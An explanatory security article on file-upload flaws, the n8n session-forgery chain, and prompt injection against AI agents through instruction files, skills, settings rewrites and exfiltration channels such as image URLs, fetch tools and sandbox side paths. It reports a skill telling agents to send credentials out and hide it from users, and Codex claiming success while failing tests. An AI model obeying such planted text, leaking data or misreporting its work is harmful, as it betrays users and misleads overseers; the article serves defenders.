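Many uploaded files never need to open as web pages. For these, *Securely hosting user data in modern web applications* (Dworken; also published on Google's security blog, 2023) recommends that the server always send a well-known content type that can't contain scripts. If in doubt, the server can use application/octet-stream, the general label for binary data. The guidance combines this with several headers so that a mistake in one is less likely to leave the site vulnerable.

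A type allow-list is a short list of formats that the browser may display. The server makes the browser download everything else. HotCRP's intended list is plain text, PDF, GIF, JPEG and PNG. It excludes SVG for good reason, although many developers would consider SVG just another picture format. The list has to control the file-type label that the server sends. Open WebUI had a list of permitted audio types, but checked it only against the type the attacker declared.

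A site can force a download by using the Content-Disposition header to make the browser save a file instead of opening it. This would have stopped the audio, HTML upload and profile picture attacks. If the victim then opens the saved file, its script runs from their own computer, outside the tool's origin, and can't read the token. The header causes little inconvenience for pictures, because the site's own pages can still show them, but more for documents that people want to read in the browser.

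Nosniff makes the browser use the server's label without examining the bytes. When Böck gave the talk, Firefox and Edge ignored it if a user opened a file directly. MDN's *X-Content-Type-Options header* now describes it as covering that case too, so a file labelled text/plain stays text even if it contains HTML. The header is worth setting on every response, but it would probably have stopped none of the five Open WebUI flaws. In each, the server's label or the page's own code already caused the browser to treat the content as something that could run scripts.

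A tool that lets users view HTML files must isolate them. A sandboxed frame works if it keeps the file in a separate origin, but W3C points out that it does little if an attacker can persuade the victim to open the file outside the frame. The server can avoid this gap by sending the sandbox instruction in the file's own CSP header, which applies wherever the file opens. In the terminal preview case, according to OSV, operators who had already set a restrictive CSP for those files weren't exposed. Dworken thinks a CSP sandbox is probably enough for most sites, but not for those worried about attacks on the browser itself, because some browsers run sandboxed pages in the same process as the main site.

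The oldest solution is to serve user files from a separate domain, so that a script in one of them can't read the main site's storage or cookies. Böck calls this the safest option but says it is often impractical. The main difficulty is checking who is logged in, because the separate domain can't read the main site's login cookie either. The site has to rely on secret links, which work for anyone who obtains them, or set a second login cookie, which many browsers restrict. Files from different users also share the separate domain, so a malicious file may be able to read another user's data.

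Google's newer design gives each file a random subdomain and registers the parent domain on the public suffix list, so browsers treat its subdomains as separate sites. The main application fetches the file using the user's normal login, then passes it to a small page on the subdomain to display. This solves both problems but takes considerably more engineering. A small organisation that runs its own chat server at a single address will probably find it much easier to add forced downloads and a CSP sandbox.

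The Office preview needs a different fix because the dangerous HTML is part of the chat page, not a file the browser opens separately. Open WebUI has to clean the converted document before inserting it, or show it in a properly isolated frame.

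## How can a mislabelled upload request expose the keys that sign sessions?

A server can also mistake one type of data for another while reading the request that carries a file. This can be worse than a malicious script in a browser, because the attacker doesn't need to log in or get a victim to open anything. One such flaw, published in January 2026, let an attacker create an administrator's session on n8n, a popular tool for building automated workflows that often include AI models.

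### The label on the request

A browser sends an uploaded file inside an HTTP request, which has its own content type. For a form with an attachment, the type is normally multipart/form-data, meaning that the request contains several parts. One part might be a name typed into a box, and another might be the file notes.txt, labelled text/plain. Many other requests contain JSON, a text format for structured data, and are labelled application/json.

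Each format needs its own parser, the code that turns raw bytes into data the application can use. A server has to know a request's format before it can read the contents, so it usually chooses the parser from the request's label, which the sender writes. Request-type confusion occurs when a server parses a request as one type and later code handles the result as another.

### How n8n mistook a request for an upload

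The flaw, CVE-2026-21858, was in n8n's web forms, which companies use for tasks such as collecting CVs. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026), written by the researcher at the security firm Cyera who found the flaw, explains how n8n handled a normal upload. The upload parser saved the file under a random name in a temporary folder and recorded its location. The form's code then used that record to find the file and copy it into the workflow. As a sensible precaution, n8n did not let the sender choose where the file was saved.

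A general parser handled requests with any other label and put the sender's data in memory where the form's code looked for the upload record. n8n's chat feature checked that a request was a file upload before using the record, but the form feature didn't.

An attacker could therefore label a form submission as JSON and include a false upload record pointing to a file already on the server. The form's code would then copy that file into the workflow as if the attacker had uploaded it.

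This only moved the file into the workflow, so the attacker still needed a way to read it. Attias demonstrated one with a company knowledge base, where employees add documents through a form and ask a chat assistant about them. Attias used the flaw to add one of the server's system files, then asked the assistant about it and received the contents.

The confusion happened in ordinary code before the language model received anything. This was not prompt injection, because the assistant was answering a question from its document collection, as its developers intended. The model made the attack more convenient, since Attias could ask for a particular detail instead of searching through a file. But an attacker could also manage without a model. n8n's *Security Advisory* describes a vulnerable workflow in which the form returns a file to the person who filled it in.

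### Why the attacker could forge a session

n8n keeps users logged in with a JWT stored in a cookie. The token contains the user's ID and part of a hash, a short code calculated from the user's email address and password data. n8n signs the token with a secret key that is different for each installation. To forge a valid token, an attacker needs both the user's record and the key.

In a standard self-hosted installation, the encryption key and the default database were on the same disk, and n8n's documentation page *Specify user folder path* confirms that they are in the same folder. Attias used the flaw to load the database into the knowledge base and asked the assistant for the administrator's details. Attias then loaded the settings file the same way to get the key, created a token, and logged in as the administrator.

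The attacker forged the session token rather than stealing it, so protecting the administrator's browser wouldn't have helped. Shortening n8n's sessions, which last 168 hours by default according to n8n's *User management and 2FA*, wouldn't have helped either. Changing the administrator's password should have invalidated the forged token, since the hash depends on the password data, but the attacker could have read the database again and forged a new one.

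With administrator access, Attias created a workflow that used a built-in n8n feature to run a command on the server. An n8n server often holds API keys, OAuth tokens and database passwords for the services it connects, so an attacker who controls it may be able to reach those services too.

### How many servers were really exposed?

The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0, and Cyera estimated that it affected 100,000 servers. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the monitoring group Shadowserver first found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations, then about 59,500. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 26,512.

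Censys identified servers by their version of n8n, and Shadowserver probably did too. A version number doesn't show whether strangers can open a form on a server or read a file back from it. For this reason, King (2026) argues in *The Ni8mare Test* that the danger was much smaller than the headlines suggested. King's searches found about 70,000 n8n servers, but only 76 with the chat component visible. King's employer, the security firm Horizon3.ai, found no customers with an exploitable setup, and King advised that the update probably didn't need to be a company's top priority.

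King is right that 100,000 is a poor estimate of how many servers a stranger could have taken over. The severity score doesn't help estimate that number, because it rates the damage where a vulnerable setup exists, not how common that setup is. But 76 is probably too low, because the search covered only one way of reading files back and missed chat pages on internal company networks, where an employee could carry out the attack. King also notes that a logged-in user could download the copied file from n8n's record of past workflow runs.

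Operators also had trouble telling whether their setups were vulnerable. n8n's advisory lists two conditions, a form that starts a workflow and a final step that returns a file. That list looks too narrow, because Attias read the files through a chat assistant. n8n later corrected the advisory to say that forms without an upload field were vulnerable too, which makes sense because the attack doesn't require a file. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) still describes the flaw as affecting forms that accept uploads. Updating was safer than trying to identify every vulnerable workflow.

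### Seven weeks between the fix and the warning

Cyera reported the flaw on 9 November 2025, and n8n released the fix in version 1.121.0 on 18 November. The flaw received its CVE number on 6 January 2026, and Cyera published the details the next day. n8n says it waited so that customers could update and attackers would have less chance to exploit the flaw before a fix was available. In CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*, Attias suggests that n8n was probably also busy fixing other bugs.

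The delay helped customers who install updates promptly, and n8n updated its own cloud service automatically. But people running their own servers had no particular reason to hurry until 7 January. According to Rapid7, another researcher published a working exploit the same day, so anyone who had waited for a warning had very little time to update.

Sources differ on which versions are vulnerable. n8n's advisory lists 1.65 to 1.120.4 and adds that every 2.x version already has the fix. NIST's *CVE-2026-21858 Detail* (2026) likewise lists versions from 1.65.0 up to but not including 1.121.0. Censys lists everything before 1.121.0, which wrongly includes versions older than 1.65. An AI-written summary by the security firm Intruder contains the most dangerous error, giving the affected versions as "up to and including 1.65.0". Someone running version 1.100 could conclude that their server was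 safe, although the official description on the same page shows that it was vulnerable.

Version 1.121.0 of n8n fixes this flaw but is no longer a good version to run. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) lists two other serious flaws, fixed in versions 1.121.1 and 1.121.3, and reports that support for all 1.x versions was expected to end by the beginning of March 2026.

### A script labelled as an image

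A smaller flaw, CVE-2026-5728, affected lollms, an open-source application for running language models. Its chat page let users attach images. The request was a real upload and went to the right parser, but the server relied only on the sender's label to decide whether the file was an image. A logged-in user could label a Python script as a PNG image, and the server would save it with its original extension.

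The test ended there. The script didn't run, no credential leaked, and the language model wasn't involved. The direct harm is that a user can fill the disk with unwanted files, which the server records as images. The greater risk is that another part of the application later runs one of these files or displays it as a web page. The flaw's medium severity score of 6.5 seems fair for what the test showed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32123 · Lollms · Lollms* (2025) listed no fixed version when it was last updated in April 2026.

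The same flaw was more exposed in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Corgea's *Flowise has Arbitrary File Upload via MIME Spoofing* reports that anyone could upload a script labelled as a PDF without logging in, and warns that session cookies could be stolen if a victim later opened a malicious file in a browser. The theft would also require another feature to serve the file as a web page, and the published test covered only the upload.

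In all three flaws, the server trusted a label written by the attacker, as it did with the Open WebUI sound file that opened as a web page. But in n8n, the mislabelled data became a trusted record on the server rather than a page in someone's browser, so browser protections such as sandboxed frames and forced downloads have no effect on it.

### Checking the request before using it

The security firm Miggo analysed n8n's patch and found that it added the same check to three functions that handle uploaded files. Each function now requires the request to be multipart/form-data. This is safer than relying on every feature to check the request first, which the form feature did not do.

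Checking the request's label is enough to stop this attack because the label determines which parser n8n uses. A true multipart request goes to the upload parser, which creates its own record. The same check wouldn't have fixed lollms, where a file's label doesn't determine what the file contains. Its server needs to open the file with an image library and reject anything that fails to decode. Saving a re-encoded copy is safer still because it removes any extra data the attacker has attached to a real image.

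### Keeping file locations out of requests

A more thorough fix is to never accept a file's location from a request. The server can keep its own record of each upload somewhere that request data can't overwrite, and give the sender only a random ID. An attacker then can't point the server at the settings file, even if a later feature omits the label check.

The server also has to check who owns the file behind an ID. *CVE-2026-54009* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in how Open WebUI handled images in chat requests. If the image address wasn't a web address or image data, the server treated it as the ID of a stored file and didn't check whether the user owned that file. An attacker who supplied the ID of another user's file could have the server pass it to the model, then ask the model to describe or transcribe it. As in Attias's demonstration,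 the model read out a file that ordinary code should not have given it. Open WebUI fixed the flaw in version 0.9.6.

Attackers can also supply file locations through less obvious routes. GitLab's *GHSA-2x35-3fw4-9jr4* (2026) describes a July flaw in n8n's email feature. n8n didn't check that a message's body was plain text, so the mail library could interpret a specially structured value as the location of a file on the server. Only an unusual setup was vulnerable, but the flaw still had a severity score of 8.6. Checking the request's label wouldn't have caught it, because the confusion was over a single value inside the request.

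### Keeping the signing key away from workflow files

An attacker who can read some files still can't forge a session without the signing key. n8n had tried to protect the key by blocking access to its own folder, which GitLab says has been the default since version 1.2.1. Attias read the key from that folder anyway, probably because the block applied to features meant for opening files and not to the form's copying step. GitLab's *GHSA-2vx9-7wpg-88jq* (2026) describes a similar gap in May, when an older n8n feature ignored the restriction on which folders workflows could read.

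n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* lists stricter defaults, including a single permitted folder for the main file-reading features. The built-in feature that runs commands is also now off unless an operator enables it, which removes the last step of Attias's attack. Another change lets only the owner of the settings file read it. That helps against other accounts on the same machine, but it wouldn't have stopped this attack, because n8n itself was reading the file and would normally be the owner.

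Operators can also supply the session-signing secret through an environment variable, a value the system gives a program when it starts, instead of storing it in the settings file. This only partly protects the secret, because a Linux program can usually read its own environment variables as if they were a file, so a flaw that reads any file may expose them too. Moving the user database to another server keeps the attacker from reading the user records that are also needed to forge a session, provided the attacker can't find the database password. A separate signing service would be safer because n8n would never hold the key, but few small organisations would want to run one.

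Separating the key also protects against undiscovered flaws. In February 2026, a month after Cyera's post, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25052* (2026) described another n8n flaw that exposed files on the server. An attacker needed a login and permission to edit workflows, but could also use this flaw to take over any account.

If an attacker may already have the key, installing the update isn't enough. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* explains that an operator can't replace the main key on an existing database and has to move to a new installation, where everyone must sign in again. The operator also has to replace every API key and OAuth secret that was stored in n8n, through the service that issued it, because someone with the old main key and a copy of the old database can still decrypt the original credentials.

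## When does an agent treat a file as its own instructions?

Coding agents, which write and run code on a user's own computer, give some files more authority than others because of the files' names. Suppose the minutes in notes.txt include the line "install this package first". An agent asked to summarise the minutes should treat that line as something a colleague wrote. If somebody saves the same text as AGENTS.md in the folder where the agent starts, the agent loads it before doing any work and treats it as guidance. The text is visible, and the software reads it correctly.

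### Files that agents load by name

Developers write instruction files so that they don't have to tell an agent the same things in every session, such as how to run a project's tests. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and several other agents read AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code began in September to also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md.

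The blog KernelTalks explains that when two instruction files conflict, the agent should follow the one nearest the file being edited, and that anything the user types should override both. But this is only a convention, and each tool finds and ranks the files in its own way.

An attacker therefore needs to put a file with the right name in the right place. A project copied from the internet may already contain such a file. NVIDIA's AI red team showed that a malicious dependency, outside code that a project installs, could plant instructions for Codex in AGENTS.md. That attacker could already run code on the machine, so the file mainly gave them influence over what the agent did next.

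Whether an agent follows malicious text depends on the text's location as well as its content. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found in *Bad Memory* that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own instruction files, but malicious text already in those files could affect current and later sessions. They compare this to stored cross-site scripting (XSS) because the agent reloads the text each time it starts.

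### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack that the company's software stopped on a customer's computer. Codex was about to install function-color, a known malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

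Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. They built a page that did this, which shows the route works but not that the attacker used it. Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first.

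The user then has to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman says people do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports that about half its customers run an agent there, but its customers are companies, and a company may be counted even if only one employee does this. People who never start an agent in Downloads avoid this route, so the firm overstates the risk when it warns that everyone who uses both these assistants and a browser is exposed.

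Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. The Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and a website can add an AGENTS.md file afterwards.

The planted file contained an instruction for Codex to add a tool server to its own settings. Agents connect to such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a local server is a program that the agent starts. Starting this one installed the malicious package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run in later Codex sessions in any folder, and deleting AGENTS.md alone wouldn't stop it.

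Weizman and Samet report that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. They think the file's length (13 KB) and dull tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

Researchers tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file they had written themselves, which nobody has found on a customer's machine. In it, they asked the agent to save a settings change that would send its requests to their server instead of Anthropic's, and they described the change as a company's internal gateway. Each request carries the user's login token, so whoever runs the server can copy the token and take over the account. Claude Code made the change about half the time, although it normally asks a person to approve changes like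 this and often refuses suspicious ones.

In the Claude Code test, the attacker gets the login token directly, whereas in the Codex attack they get to run a program on the user's computer. What they can steal then depends on what that program can reach.

### Is there really nothing to patch?

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. The firm blames the combination of two features that are harmless separately, agents' trust in the folder they work in and websites' ability to write to Downloads. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response to the research from either company as of 2 November.

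Developers can't solve this problem by deleting one faulty line of code, but they can change the design. They could stop treating Downloads as a project folder, ask the user again when a new instruction file appears, or prevent an agent from editing its own settings. Anthropic has already released an update that blocks a related attack. Gadgil and colleagues describe how, before the update, a malicious npm package could alter Claude Code's memory files and affect every project on the machine.

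Smaller patches may leave the underlying weakness in place. Backslash Security used an AGENTS.md file to take credentials from Codex, and a later update stopped the specific text the firm had used from working. The firm says that Codex's safety checks still depend on which mode it runs in, and warns against using the unattended mode on projects from strangers.

### A poisoned skill in Copilot Cowork

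A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular job. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's office agent (a different product from Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which also had a data leak), keeps each user's skills in their OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference talk in which a speaker from the security firm Altered Security exploited this.

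The speaker's fictional victim was a finance chief who used a skill to summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account. A phishing message that claimed to be from the personnel department led the victim to hand over an authorisation code, which the attacker used to get into the victim's OneDrive. The attacker then replaced the skill's instructions with a version that still summarised the newsletters but also collected personal information from the mailbox and saved it in a file.

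The attacker waited for the victim to run the skill as usual, then read the saved file in OneDrive. It contained a Netflix password, temporary login details and a credit card number. The attacker never logged in to Gmail, since control of the OneDrive account was enough to misuse the agent's Gmail access.

The agent was unlikely to refuse, because it was only saving the user's information in the user's own storage. But the attack was hard to build and, according to the speaker, worked for only about two months. Microsoft is adding more data protection to Cowork.

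People also share skills and instruction files openly, so attackers can spread malicious ones without phishing. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a skill submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. The skill told an agent to send API keys and other credentials to an outside address as "maintenance", and not to mention this to the user. It went undetected for almost two months, probably because it was written in ordinary sentences. Its submission to VirusTotal doesn't show that anyone lost credentials to it.

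A shared file can stay harmless until the agent is given a particular task. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) considers a file that makes the agent replace one specific legitimate package with a malicious one, only when a task needs that package. Someone who tested the file on other tasks would probably notice nothing.

### When project text changes the agent's settings

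A model may refuse an instruction in a file, but if it writes that instruction into a settings file, ordinary software carries it out later without any further check by the model. The Codex attack worked this way, and a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, allowed the same thing.

The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports findings by the security firm Mindgard. The victim had to open a malicious project through its workspace file, which describes the project to the editor, and then send the agent any message. Text in the project led the agent to read sensitive information on the computer and write it into the editor's settings. Another feature used those settings to contact an outside server and sent the information with the request.

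The attack worked even if the user had marked the workspace as untrusted. Mindgard tested version 0.7.45 on Windows. Amazon says it fixed the flaw in its 15 January update, seven months before the news report.

In June, Amazon fixed another Kiro flaw, CVE-2026-10591, with a severity score of 8.8. Hidden instructions on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its list of MCP servers, which could let an attacker run commands. Because the agent could turn ordinary web text into a permanent setting, the attacker didn't need an instruction file.

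### How often agents follow planted files

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the largest set of attacks. They took rule files that developers share online and added instructions to run commands, presenting the commands as a mandatory first step for debugging. The 314 versions had aims such as gathering system information and stealing credentials. The researchers tested them on Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models from Anthropic and Google, and let the agents run commands without asking for permission.

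| Agents | What the planted file asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 | Run a command | Success in 41% to 84% of attempts, depending on the setup |
| Codex, 2026 | Change settings, which then run a program | Success in over 90% of attempts |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Send requests to another server | Success in about 50% of attempts |
| Claude Code and OpenCode, 2026 | Leave safety checks out of code | Share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points |

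The last row comes from *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026). The researchers gave agents 36 programming tasks, with and without a malicious file that presented safety checks as bad engineering. The file had no consistent effect. In four of six comparisons, the agents wrote slightly more secure code with the file than without it.

The type of request probably explains part of the difference. An agent either runs a command or doesn't, while its coding style also depends on everything the model has learned about programming. The study was also too small to rule out a real effect, because each agent tried each task only once per version of the file, and a change of fewer than six tasks could have been due to chance.

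Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex with four models in the made-up workspace of a software engineer. Whenever the agent created a Python file, one planted rule required it to add code that would read and print the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. The rule described this code as a licence check. The attacks' success varied widely with the model and the attacker's aim, so a result for one agent is a poor guide to another.

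A harmless instruction file can also override what the user wants. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four agents with a page of sensible rules. On some tasks, a rule to add protection against duplicate requests conflicted with another rule to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task, but Codex added the protection. Its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, although it often reported that everything was working. The tests reflect Dhuri's own reading of the rules, and each combination ran only once. Even so, users can't count on KernelTalks' principle that their request comes first.

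Agents sometimes follow instructions in files without special names. *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in README files led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. A README explains how to set up a project, so an agent asked to do the setup has to follow it. The user's request therefore gives the file much the same authority as an AGENTS.md.

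### What the remedies cost

Many code editors ask whether the user trusts a folder before they run anything in it. This takes one click per folder, but it didn't protect the Downloads folder, where the file could arrive after the user had given permission. It didn't help in Kiro either, where declining to trust the folder made no difference. Liu and colleagues also cite flaws in Claude Code and Copilot that let commands run before the question appeared. Asking again whenever an instruction file appears or changes would cover the Downloads case, but these files change often in an active project, and people who see the same question every few days tend to stop reading it.

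A team can instead approve instruction files in advance. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend listing the permitted files and reviewing each one before it enters a shared project. Heil suggests giving every skill an owner and tracking its changes, which might have revealed the replaced Cowork skill. Teams that already review code can do this with fairly little effort. It is much more work for someone whose agent updates its own notes after every session, because they have to approve each update or give up the feature.

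Signatures could automate part of this check by proving who approved a file, but a signed file can still contain unsafe instructions. It also matters who signs. On 29 October, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours under Anthropic's verified account. An Anthropic employee said that someone with access to the marketplace had uploaded it. Cursor would probably have rejected the tampered copy if it had required a signature made with a key that only Anthropic held.

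Windows and macOS mark many files that come from the internet, and use the mark to stop downloaded programs from running without approval. These checks don't cover plain text, but an agent could look for the mark itself and ignore any instruction file that has it. That would block the website route Forever Security demonstrated. It would also disable the instructions in legitimate projects downloaded as archives, at least until the user approved them. Projects copied with Git, the standard tool for sharing code, normally don't have the mark, so the check would miss malicious ones. For the Downloads folder, David's advice never to start an agent there is simpler, and mostly inconveniences people who use agents to tidy it.

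*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned projects, found that adding security rules to developers' own instruction files made agents warn users more often but didn't reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the harmful command had run. In Dhuri's tests, a separate filter between the agent and a mock service blocked every forbidden request that reached it, whatever the rules file contained. The filter blocks only actions that somebody has thought to forbid, and it blocks them even when a user has a good reason to make an exception.

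Tools could also show users a list of the files an agent has loaded. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Claude Code named the malicious file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode rarely did, even when it described the file as an attack in its reasoning. Agents recognised an attack in 18 sessions but mentioned the file in the final message in only four of them. The list should therefore come from the software that loads the files, not from the model. Users could check it in seconds, and it would have shown an unexpected AGENTS.md in Downloads. If users expect the file to be there, however, they have to read it to find the harmful part, which in the Downloads case was near the end of a long document.

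## Which credentials can an injected assistant reach, and how do they get out?

An assistant that follows a malicious instruction can leak only what it can reach, and a chat model normally can't reach the cookie that keeps its user logged in. The browser sends the cookie to the tool's server, which doesn't need to include it in the prompt, so the model doesn't receive it and can't repeat it.

In the DeepSeek attack, the model only wrote some markup, and a script in the chat page then read the session token. Reports of chatbots "leaking" session tokens often blur this distinction. If a tool displays its answers safely, an attacker who controls what the model writes has to look for other credentials, which are often available.

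### What each kind of access exposes

What an attacker can find depends on what the user and the developer have connected to the model. Many assistants have a code sandbox, an isolated environment where they run programs they write, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. Some can search the user's mailbox, and browser agents can operate web pages on the user's behalf.

| Access | Credentials an injected instruction may reach | Normally out of reach |
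|---|---|---|
| The model's context (the text it receives) | Passwords and keys in the conversation, uploaded files or system prompt | Browser cookies and localStorage |
| Code sandbox | Keys in files copied there; logins in environment variables | The user's browser; the machine that hosts the sandbox |
| Connected mailbox | Login codes, password-reset links, passwords that people have emailed | The OAuth token for the mailbox, which the tool's server keeps |
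| Browser agent | Live sessions on every site where the user is logged in; if it can run scripts, also localStorage and cookies without the HttpOnly flag | The values of HttpOnly cookies, although the browser still sends them |

The right-hand column describes ordinary good practice, which a developer can undo. For instance, anyone who can influence the model can reach an API key in the system prompt. The exposures in the rows also add up, so an assistant with a mailbox and a sandbox exposes both. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the data exposed includes at least whatever the user has shared in the chat, and every connected app adds more.

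The attacker isn't part of the conversation, so they also need an exfiltration channel, a route that carries data from the tool to a place they can read. Most of these channels work because software has to send a request to fetch anything from the web. To get a picture, for example, a program sends the server the picture's full address, which can contain almost any text. If the model writes an address on the attacker's site with a password at the end, any program that opens the address sends the password to that site, where the attacker can read it in the log.

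That program may be the user's browser, the tool's own server, code in a sandbox or a service run by someone else. Defences that restrict one often don't affect the others.

### An image that the browser loads

PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates the simplest version on HuggingChat, the chat application of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A user uploads a text file of confidential quarterly figures, adds a web page of customer reviews that contains a hidden instruction, and asks how to win back a customer who left a bad review. The model replies that the customer needs to see a visual of the quarterly figures, and writes a Markdown image whose address contains the revenue and costs from the file. When the browser requests the single-pixel image, it sends those figures to the attacker's log.

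The uploaded file in this test was harmless and belonged to the victim, so scanning uploads wouldn't have helped. The attack needed only one source containing secrets and one hostile source in the same conversation, and it didn't run any code. Sanitisers that remove scripts usually leave images in place because people want them in answers, so a chat page can be safe against XSS and still leak data through images.

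PromptArmor, a security firm, recommends that HuggingChat adopt a strong Content Security Policy (CSP) and stop loading images from outside sites unless the user has seen the full address and approved it. The firm reported the problem on 1 December 2025 and published its findings after Hugging Face's security team had not responded.

User approval only prevents a leak if it comes before any data is sent. In a January 2026 test of Notion AI, the assistant in the document application Notion, a user uploaded a CV containing hidden instructions and asked the assistant to update a hiring tracker. The assistant proposed an edit that included an image whose address contained the tracker's contents. The browser loaded the image to display the proposed edit, which sent the data out before the user could reject the edit.

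### A tool that opens web pages

Many assistants can also open web pages from the provider's own servers, where a CSP has no effect.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, shows an attack on Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, which includes Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for shared documents. The user uploads a guide to managing a backlog, of the kind people find online, and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site, then open that address with its page-fetching tool, all without asking for approval. The user gets the ticket suggestions they wanted, and if they reopen the chat later, it contains no evidence of the attack.

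The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search for Rovo. That setting stopped Rovo from searching but left it the tool for opening search results. An administrator could reasonably have assumed that the setting cut Rovo off from outside sites. Rovo also displayed Markdown images in its answers, so blocking that tool alone would have left a second way to send data out.

PromptArmor's test sent out tickets and documents, not credentials. But the same method works on anything Rovo can read, including data from other services the organisation has connected. Engineers sometimes paste passwords and keys into tickets, so an attacker who collects enough tickets has a fair chance of finding a credential that works.

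*Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, an article on Atlassian's community site, had answered "No". It argues that Rovo sits between the file and the model, where it filters content and applies Atlassian's permission controls before the model generates anything. PromptArmor's result is direct evidence against that answer. Filters may well catch some hidden instructions, but permission controls help much less, because the victim was allowed to read everything that Rovo sent to the attacker.

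Atlassian acknowledged receipt of PromptArmor's report in May but didn't reply to two later messages. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published on 5 August. According to The Hacker News (2026), customers had no patch and could only restrict which apps and groups used Rovo. Reports that Atlassian has fixed a Rovo flaw may refer to a different one, fixed on 8 July, in which a link could load an attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat.

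### An approved address and the attacker's own key

Code in a sandbox can send requests too, so operators often allow it to contact only a short list of addresses. The list for Claude's sandbox included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who had found the DeepSeek flaw, showed that an attacker could use this access to get data out. Injected instructions made Claude save text from the user's chats in a file and upload it through the Files API, which lets developers store files for Claude to work on. The upload used an API key from Rehberger's account, so the file went there.

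Attackers usually want to steal API keys, but here the attacker supplied one. The network rule allowed the request because it went to Anthropic. Anthropic's server then correctly stored the file for the key's owner. Neither the rule nor the server checked whether the key and the data had the same owner.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had the same weakness when it launched in January 2026. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that blocked almost every outside address but allowed Anthropic's API. Within days, researchers used a document disguised as a skill to make Cowork upload a confidential file using the researchers' API key. The potential loss was greater than in an ordinary chat because users give Cowork access to folders on their computers. Such a folder can easily contain a forgotten settings file with passwords that the user never meant to share.

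### A service that sandboxes share

ChatGPT's code sandbox is supposed to have no direct connection to the internet, but the security company Check Point found ways around this twice in 2026. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described the first in March, a hidden path from the sandbox to the internet. With a single malicious prompt, an attacker could use this path to leak the user's messages and uploaded files. An attacker could also use the path to remotely control a command line inside the sandbox.

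The technique that Check Point published in September didn't require an internet connection. Code in the sandbox sometimes needs extra software, which OpenAI supplied through an internal package store. TechRadar explains that sandboxes belonging to different accounts couldn't contact each other but could all reach this store. They could also attach text or data to items in the store, and any sandbox could read what another had attached. If the data was too large for one attachment, the sender could split it across several.

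The attacker left a command in the store from their own ordinary ChatGPT account. A planted instruction made the victim's ChatGPT read the command while answering a normal question, carry it out and leave the result there. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports that, in the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The victim saw only the answer to their question.

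Check Point lists three ways to deliver the instruction: a malicious prompt that the user pastes in, a shared conversation, and a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. It didn't use an uploaded file for this attack.

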